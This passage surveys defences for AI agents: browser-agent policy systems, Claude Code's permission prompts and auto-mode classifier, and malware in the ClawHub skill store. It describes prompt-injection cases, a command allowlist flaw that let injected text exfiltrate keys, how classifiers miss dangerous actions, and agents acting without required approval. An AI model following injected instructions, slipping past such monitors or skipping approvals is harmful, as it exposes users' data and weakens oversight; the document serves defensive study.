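| Comment on issue 746 | No | Only if the policy specifies the issue number |
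| Create a token that gives access to the code | No | Yes |
| Add an attacker to the project | No | Yes |
| Delete the project | No | Yes |
| Open the user's email | No | Yes |
| Put private information in the comment | No | No, because the request looks like any other comment |

Meng and colleagues tested a GitLab task of this kind. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's goals directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12 under a policy that allowed only reading and writing issues. This confirms that the enforcement works, but the test covered only attacks that needed a forbidden action. The researchers left out the benchmark's attacks on Reddit, most of which use permitted comments to harass people or send them phishing links. They also didn't measure how many tasks a real agent could finish under these restrictions.

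In a broader test, three models chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks. They picked exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Some errors gave the agent too much access, while others would have stopped it from finishing. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. The models were less reliable at filling in conditions. On the 32 shopping tasks with conditions, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases.

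Checking requests slowed a series of page visits by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the length of the sitemap. The delay would hardly matter in practice, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

Even a well-chosen condition may not express what the user meant. An agent allowed to check out a cart worth less than $50 could check out two carts worth $49 each. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting purchases, but someone has to think to set the limit.

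### Pages that mix trusted and untrusted text

One way to stop an agent from carrying data between origins is to apply the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which tracks the origin of everything the agent reads and prompts the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in their own tests and slowed the browser by less than 6%.

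*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that SOPGuard sets its boundary in the wrong place. It gives one example of a harmless transfer that SOPGuard interrupts and one of a leak that SOPGuard misses.

In the harmless case, the user asks the agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine, so the agent has to take the product's name from a deals site and look it up on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed none in 21 of them. In the leak case, a private message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Because the address and the profile are on the same site, SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked it every time.

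SPIDES applies information flow control to parts of a page. On a shop's product page, the operator might mark the name and price as trusted, a customer's review as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The agent sees placeholders for the review and the card number. It can ask to see the hidden content, but SPIDES then restricts what it may do next.

Because of the semantic gap, SPIDES can't tell what a click will do. It therefore treats any click on a site where the user might have an account as potentially consequential, and asks for approval if untrusted text could have influenced the click. It is more lenient about typing into a form without submitting it. In the recovery email example, SPIDES allowed the agent to type the address into the profile but blocked the click on "Save changes". This leniency assumes that websites don't act on text until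 someone submits it, which isn't true of sites that save automatically.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. In most attacks, the attacker directly chose the agent's next actions whenever hostile text reached the model, so the results don't depend on how well a model resists them. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models. Between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which was not designed to stop many of them.

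SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about 86%, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because hiding login details from the main model avoided some refusals by Anthropic's safety filters. SPIDES lost much less performance than CaMeL did on AgentDojo, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

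SPIDES requires more of the user's attention than SOPGuard, requesting approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task compared with 0.22. The researchers also assumed that the user always recognises a dangerous request. SPIDES can't distinguish between people on the same site, so a label that allows a social network to receive a private message can't specify which of the network's users may read it.

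### Who writes the rules

Zverev and colleagues labelled their imitation websites themselves, but on the real web, SPIDES would need site operators to label user comments and private data. ceLLMate would need them to publish sitemaps. A phone app's developer declares what the app needs, but no developer does this for a task that a user gives an agent in plain language, because "there is no app developer and there is no app" (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*).

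Both groups are optimistic that website operators will cooperate. Meng and colleagues compare a sitemap to the content security policies that many sites already publish, and expect developers to write one to protect their users. Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the descriptions that sites provide for screen readers. But Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will soon offer MCP tools, because encrypted connections took about two decades to reach a majority of sites. The same doubt applies to sitemaps. If a site's sitemap is missing or incorrect, ceLLMate leaves users with the protection they have today.

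Website operators may have a stronger motive to help if doing so also makes agents work better. In 2026 Google introduced WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a site offer agents named tools instead of buttons. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) reports that it was on trial in Chrome 149. Writing a rule for a tool called "add comment" is much easier than writing one for a click, though the rule still has to cover the values in each call.

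Leaving the decision to the user may not protect them, because the agent can press some of the buttons meant for the user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of a billing page. A note on the page, claiming that an access review is holding up the work, leads the agent to a consent screen on another site, where it grants access that the user never mentioned. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend reserving some actions for real users, through controls that an agent can't operate. They don't expect warnings to be enough. Claude for Chrome displays the words "HIGH RISK" when a user lets it act freely. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection will remain a problem for AI browsers, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people not to use these browsers for now.

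## Coding agents: permissions and user approval

IsolateGPT, SPIDES and Chrome's agent ask the user before taking certain risky steps. Coding agents rely heavily on user approval because they run commands on the programmer's own machine. Anthropic has published figures on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, respond to these requests. Phone makers tried asking users for permission long before these systems did.

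### Permissions on Android

In early versions of Android, developers listed the permissions an app needed in a file packaged with it. An app without permission to read contacts, for example, could not open the phonebook. Before installing an app, the user saw the list and could either accept all of it or cancel.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The researchers themselves discovered only after writing their question about the camera permission that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission.

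The lists did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions, and Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could warn others through reviews.

Phones later began prompting users for permission at the moment an app needs something, such as the user's location. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this suits phone apps because each app uses only a handful of protected resources and the user is already tapping through its screens.

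### Why an agent can't declare its permissions

An Android app does the same few jobs for every user, but a coding agent's tasks can range from correcting a spelling mistake to moving a database, so no single list of permissions can be both short and sufficient. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the system would have to work out the agent's privileges from each request and adjust them as the work proceeds.

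Asking at the time of use doesn't suit agents well either. One request can require dozens of commands, and a prompt for each would interrupt the user so often that there would be little point in having an agent. An agent's permissions are also much broader than a phone's, since permission to run Python covers anything a Python program can do, while permission to use the camera covers one device.

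### The exempt command in Claude Code

Claude Code asked for approval before running many shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, but it exempted those its developers considered safe. In 2025, one of the exempt commands turned out to be a networking command that could send data to an outside server. An attacker who got instructions into the context window could make Claude Code read a file of passwords or access keys and send out the contents without asking the user for approval.

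The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), rates the flaw as high severity (7.1 out of 10). Debian's *CVE-2025-55284* attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 and later forced users of old versions to update.

The exemption broke the principle of least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent doesn't always need access to every shell command with unrestricted inputs. The repair fixed this exemption, but any list of safe commands depends on whoever writes it foreseeing everything each command can do.

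### How carefully users read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, but they may have done so because they disliked the proposed code rather than over security concerns.

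Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode had allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

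The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify changing the product's default setting. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is too low for approval to serve as the main defence.

Many users had already reduced the number of approval prompts themselves. By June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered Python and similar programs, so they let the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

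*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants were fairly comfortable giving coding agents limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Trust in the agent and time pressure also affected how closely they reviewed its requests. The paper recommends that approval prompts make clear whether the user can undo an action, and let the user reject a whole approach instead of one command at a time.

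### A model that approves commands

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a decision by another model. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Each proposed action goes through up to three steps:

1. Ordinary code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
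2. A fast classifier examines most other actions and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it answers that the action should be blocked, a slower check reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a dangerous action. It also doesn't see tool results, because an attacker's text would appear there. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspected injections.

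Anthropic measured the errors in an early version.

| Test | Cases | Error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions that went beyond a real request | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

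The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

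The safety company Apollo Research later attacked auto mode with invented scenarios. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. In a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, which suggests the improvement was not limited to known examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The attackers had also optimised their text against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Nasr and colleagues found that defences can do well on such tests and still fail against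 attacks designed to defeat them.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

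Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. In one trial, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set it to "Needs approval". The only way they found to prevent this was to remove its access to the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required permission.

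### Sandboxes around the command

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a command can reach and which servers it can contact. These limits apply even when misleading text has deceived the agent. Within them, the agent can work without asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

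However, sandboxes take more work to set up. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer requires an exception to the sandbox's limits. The agent can also misuse the access it is given. For example, an agent allowed to write to the project and contact the company's code server can still send faulty code there.

Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment because probabilistic checks will always miss something. It adds that many of its most surprising security failures have also occurred in containment.

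### Rules written by users

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do, as phone owners can for apps in their settings. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

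One group of users approved or denied every agent action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
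| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although the difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

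Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Every user in the third group who was asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and that call counted as unrequested only because the assigned task didn't mention it. Users also had no real money or messages at stake. Still, people in all three groups blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. People in these groups saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and a large share of those prompts should have been refused. Prompts may therefore work better when they are rare and easy to understand, though the two experiments differ too much to prove it.

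### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues propose a permission assistant that learns from a user's past choices. They asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant should share in situations involving health, finance and entertainment. Their system gives a language model some of a user's earlier answers and combines the model's prediction with the choices of similar users.

The predictions matched the users' answers 85.1% of the time, and the predictions with the highest confidence matched 94.4% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history from the user, and adding answers from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

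An assistant with these error rates could handle minor choices and leave the rest to the user. It is less suitable for passwords or medical records, because data shared by mistake can't be recalled. The user answers it learns from may also be poor. Participants often allowed too much or too little, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An assistant that learned from someone who approves 97% of prompts without reading them would approve nearly everything too.

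### A policy for each task

Two systems from 2025, Conseca and Progent, replace standing permissions with rules for the task at hand. For example, deleting an email is reasonable when the user has asked to clear out junk, but not when the user wants a summary of the inbox. Conseca derives a policy for each request from trusted context, so a hostile email should not influence the policy. Progent's rules cover both the tool and the values passed to it. Michael and Roesner note that Progent users can choose among three responses when an action breaks a rule. In both systems, ordinary code enforces the policy.

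This example policy for a small task is adapted from one by Wei and Xiong. The user has asked the agent to summarize the third quarter's expenses and send the summary to their manager, Alice.

| Part of the policy | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Reading | The third quarter's receipts |
| Sending | The summary, to Alice only |
| Condition | Alice must approve before the summary goes out |
| Finding the address | The agent may look it up in the staff directory |
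| Duration | 24 hours, on the user's own device |

If one of the receipts contains the words "also copy finance-bob", the model may try to do so, but the policy check will block it. If the agent proposes sending the receipts to an online analysis service, the system first offers a plan that does the work locally. It presents the online plan to the user as a separate request for more access and states what would be disclosed.

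The policy is hard to get right. One that a model writes from a vague request may be too broad or may block a step the task needs, and researchers still can't reliably prove that a policy matches what the user meant. None of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed combined low user effort, precisely defined policies and enforcement by predictable code.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that most systems of this type, including Conseca and Progent, concentrate on simple indirect injections and single tool calls. In their smart-home example, an agent can read messages left by guests and open the front door for the owner. Both abilities are legitimate, so the policy also has to prevent a guest's message from causing the door to open.

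SEAgent labels every tool and tracks how information moves between tools and between agents. None of the attacks in its developers' benchmark tests succeeded, and the system completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The design assumes that the tools are trustworthy, which would exclude many third-party apps.

### Permissions and effects

Permission to call a tool determines little about what the call will do. Wei and Xiong point out that permission to use an email tool doesn't specify which email. A tool can also start forwarding data to another company while keeping the same name and inputs. And if two agents each have permission to make one purchase, they can buy the same flight twice.

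Wei and Xiong propose granting effects instead, such as reading a particular file, disclosing a summary to Alice or spending up to $50. Let C be the set of effects that the user has granted. For each call c, the tool's operator signs a list, κ(c), of everything the call could cause. The system allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C, meaning that every listed effect is one the user granted. If the list is complete, then

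actual effects of c ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C,

so nothing can happen outside the grant, whatever the model has read. An email to Bob would disclose the summary to Bob, which is not in C, and the system would refuse it. If the email tool's list says only that it can send information to anyone, the system would refuse even the email to Alice.

The guarantee depends on complete lists of effects, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that nobody can fully verify such a list for an outside service with hidden workings. They present a formal model and have not measured a deployed system. Coding agents would be an especially hard case because a shell command can start a program that the agent wrote a minute earlier, and no operator has signed a list of that program's effects. For such commands, a sandbox is a practical substitute because it limits which files and servers a program can reach, and nobody has to predict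 what the program will do.

### The Rule of Two

Developers who can't specify every effect an agent may have can still limit which capabilities it combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as human approval.

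The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, as well as data leaks. A developer can apply the rule before building anything, without estimating how often a model resists attacks.

Willison objected that two of the properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads hostile web pages and can change things might delete files or publish false information without access to private data. The rule lowers the risk in that case but doesn't make the agent safe.

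The rule also does little to help programmers, whose agents usually need all three properties. A coding agent reads software packages and web pages written by strangers, works on private code and runs commands. Under the rule, such an agent needs supervision. If that means a person approving each command, the protection depends on whether that person is still paying attention after fifty prompts.

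## ClawHub: store review and malware scanning

When a coding agent asks for approval, the software behind the request is already on the programmer's machine, whereas an app store's reviewers and scanners can examine software before anyone installs it. ClawHub, a store of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw, runs several scanners on each add-on, and in 2026 its operators published each scanner's findings.

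### Skills, OpenClaw and ClawHub

The add-ons are agent skills. Each is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a short description and instructions in plain language. Some skills also include scripts and reference documents. A skill for reviewing code might tell the agent to read every source file, run a bundled script on each one and write a report. The agent keeps only the name and description in its context window until a task seems to need the skill, then loads the full instructions. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use the same format.

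To install a skill, the user copies its folder to where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the skill can then use all the agent's files, network access and passwords.

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. The skill directory ClawHub held more than 67,000 skills by May 2026. Another directory, skills.sh, listed over 1.3 million that October.

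### What Amazon's reviewers missed

Amazon opened its voice assistant, Alexa, to outside developers in 2015. Amazon also calls its add-ons skills, but they are conventional programs that run on the developer's server, which Alexa contacts when the user says the right phrase. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied 90,194 Alexa skills and submitted some of their own to test Amazon's review.

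Amazon checked that each Alexa skill worked as described, followed Amazon's content rules, and rejected requests that didn't come from Amazon. It did not check again when a developer changed the program on the server. The researchers got a trip planner approved, then changed it to ask users for their phone numbers, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Alexa had a permission for accessing phone numbers, but a skill could bypass it by asking the user out loud.

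The researchers also published skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring. Amazon stopped one under the name Philips, so approval seems to have depended on which employee checked the skill. Amazon confirmed some of the problems and said it was working on countermeasures, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum.

The study found no substantial abuse of lookalike names, one of the attacks it examined. Attackers could also do less with an Alexa skill, which received only requests that matched phrases its developer had registered, whereas an OpenClaw skill can run programs on the user's computer.

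### ClawHavoc

In early 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of these appeared to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters. Some had names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

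The instructions in these skills looked professional but told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, this meant pasting a command into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer. Criminals rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic antivirus scanners can't open. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

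With this method, the malware doesn't have to be in the skill, so a scanner that examines only the skill's files may find nothing more suspicious than a link. Two other skills contained a harmful line hidden deep inside working code for searching a prediction market. Running the search gave the attacker control of the user's computer.

By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. Koi sells software for monitoring such add-ons, but others also found malware there. In a technical report for the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious. They didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, so the true number was probably higher. Eight of the 76 were still available when they published the report.

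### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe the checks that ClawHub now runs before listing a skill. It uses three kinds of scanner:

- VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on the skill's files and checks the reputation of web addresses.
- Static analysis searches the code and text for known patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords.
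- SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what the instructions and declared capabilities would let an agent do.

Another language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, reads the three results and information about the skill's origin, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published scan results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, slightly more than half. All three scanners flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the total, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner.

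These figures partly reflect how much each scanner flags. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.75% and static analysis 6.57%, so all three could not have agreed on more than 6.57%. If their flags had been unrelated, the expected number of skills with all three would have been

67,453 × 0.487 × 0.0775 × 0.0657 ≈ 167.

The actual number is nearly three times as high, so the scanners do agree more often than chance would produce, though not by much. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when two scanners always agree. VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer for 87.4% of skills, but mostly because both left most skills unflagged. Two unrelated scanners with the same flagging rates would have matched on 86.7%. Kappa for this pair is therefore

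(0.874 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867) ≈ 0.05,

and no pair scored above 0.082.

The disagreement has a pattern, which appears when the skills are grouped by ClawHub's final verdict.

| Verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
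| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues explain that VirusTotal's antivirus engines inspect the bundled files, where malware usually is, while SkillSpector concentrates on the instructions. Harmless instructions can come with a script that steals passwords, and honest instructions can still give an agent a great deal of access. One skill used the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it the top risk score of 100, but ClawHub labelled it clean because it disclosed what it did.

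This explains why SkillSpector would miss malware in a script. It doesn't fully explain why SkillSpector flagged malicious skills less often than clean ones, especially since a fake prerequisite is in the instructions, where SkillSpector should be able to find it.

The verdicts are also uncertain. The model that gives them receives the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly measure how much the model relies on VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues have not released human labels to check the verdicts against. Some skills labelled malicious would not harm the person who installs them, such as a browser tool that advertised getting past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to block bots. So the 206 malicious verdicts are not an estimate of how common malicious skills are, and Koc and colleagues don't present them as one.

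### The same risk under different names

Scanners can also appear to disagree when they have found the same problem. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for sending voice messages that put an access token in a command. Snyk's scanner reported a serious credential risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported missing user warnings but passed the skill, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

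To compare such reports, Gao and colleagues sorted each scanner's categories by where a threat comes from, how it works and what it is meant to achieve. They counted each mechanism, such as running code or tampering with dependencies, once per skill. In reports on 386 skills from public stores, 79.9% of the mechanisms were each reported by only one of four scanners, and in reports on 317 malicious skills, 82.4% were each reported by only one of three.

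Different names therefore don't account for most of the disagreement, though they may account for more than these figures indicate. In one malicious skill, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloaded and ran a script. One labeled it a supply chain attack and the other data exfiltration, so even after the sorting, it counted as two mechanisms, each reported by one scanner. The study also didn't check whether the reported risks were real.

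The best pair of scanners reported 91.5% of the mechanisms in the store skills and 94.2% of those in the malicious skills. By this measure, a third or fourth scanner adds little. Gao and colleagues also warn that several scanners can pass the same skill because they share a blind spot.

### Vulnerable, over-privileged or malicious

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from a fraction of one percent to most of them, largely because researchers count different things. A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that others can exploit, such as an access key left in a script. An over-privileged skill may be well written and its author honest, but it gives the agent more access than the job needs, as when a recipe skill can run any command.

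*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1%. It used the word for all three kinds of problem because its scanner couldn't reliably tell them apart. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) picked out 4,287 suspicious-looking skills from 98,380, ran them in a sandbox and confirmed 157 as malicious. Pandey and colleagues scored intent and access separately for 6,309 skills.

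| Study | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Malicious behaviour confirmed in a sandbox | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Patterns that strongly suggest malice | 5.2% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Skills scored as suspicious or malicious | 5.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | At least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
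| Liu and colleagues | Any malicious, careless or risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | At least one sensitive ability, such as running commands | 70% |

The confirmed figures are minimums because they miss skills that do nothing malicious in a sandbox or look innocent at first. The higher figures include many false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the store. When a language model compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects the skills belonged to, only 15 still looked suspicious. A command that looks alarming by itself may be necessary in a server administration project.

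That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the comparison left out ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, and because an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Scanners can raise many false alarms and still miss real malware. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three stores, including ClawHub, that already ran scanners.

Over-privileged skills outnumber malicious ones, and malware scanners aren't designed to find them. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,306 apparently benign skills as giving high or critical exposure, compared with 315 they had flagged as threats. They work for a company that makes the scanner they used, but they also read a random 140 of the benign skills in full and found no missed threats. A store that removed every malicious skill would still offer these 1,306, and an attacker could use a hostile email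 to exploit the access any of them provides.

### MCP servers that change after approval

MCP servers raise similar problems for stores. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description, as happened with the malicious server in the WhatsApp attack. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) explains how a poisoned description can cause unauthorised actions even when the user must approve each call.

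An early study of 1,899 open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found suspicious descriptions in only 18 of 67,057 servers. The tool poisoning rate is about 200 times the rate of suspicious descriptions, so the two studies probably used very different definitions. Neither figure should be taken as the share of servers run by attackers.

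A store also can't assume that a server will stay the same after review. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the server kept the same identifiers while something such as its description changed. The paper also counted 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't report such moves to users who have already installed the servers.

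Most of these changes may be harmless, since developers often rewrite descriptions and switch hosting companies. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but this doesn't show that the changes caused the problems. Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real.

The registry's design is a clearer problem because it doesn't record the tools a server offers, so nobody can use it to tell whether a tool's description has changed since the last review. Servers can also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers open to the internet and found that 41.6% were gone about three days later.

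### Signatures, pinned versions and declared permissions

A digital signature lets a user's software verify who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. It would help with a weakness Holzbauer and colleagues found in stores that link to skills on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If a developer gives up a GitHub account name, someone else may be able to register it and put a different skill at the old address. The weakness affected 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. If the original developer had signed the skill, the replacement would fail the signature check.

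ClawHub's signing step was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote. It would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because an attacker can sign malware too. A signature helps in judging a publisher only if the store checks the publisher's identity. Amazon failed to do this with the false Samsung and Microsoft accounts.

Pinning means accepting only one exact version. When the user approves a tool, the software can save a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's description and inputs. If the hash later changes, the software asks for approval again. Kraishan recommends that applications pin servers themselves, since the registry can't report changes to tools. Pinning would have exposed the switched description in the WhatsApp attack, but it would not reveal a change in the program behind an unchanged description. The Alexa trip planner came to ask for phone numbers through that kind of change.

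Everything a skill depends on needs to be pinned too. Pandey and colleagues found that 99% of the skills with outside dependencies left at least one unpinned. Some skills also download new instructions as they run. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, distributed a skill that told agents to check its website regularly for a new version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could use this to take over the agents of all its 1.5 million users. Pinning the original file would not prevent this, because its instructions tell the agent to fetch the new version.

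Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *@Skills* against pinning instructions for a service that keeps changing, since "frozen text against a moving service offers only the appearance of safety". Their system fetches the provider's current copy unless the user saves one. Pinned instructions do go out of date, but outdated instructions will usually just fail, while replaced ones can steal data without the user noticing. Pinning is therefore the better default for a skill that can reach passwords or money.

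Stores could also require developers to declare what a skill needs, as phone platforms do. The skill format already has a field for listing tools, but the field doesn't restrict which tools the skill can use. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the confirmation prompt for it, and the skill can still use unlisted tools. The field also has no way to declare access to passwords. Only 12.7% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues could check had the field filled in, and 59% of those entries understated what the skill could do. Phone developers tended to request too many permissions instead, because an app can't use a permission it hasn't requested.

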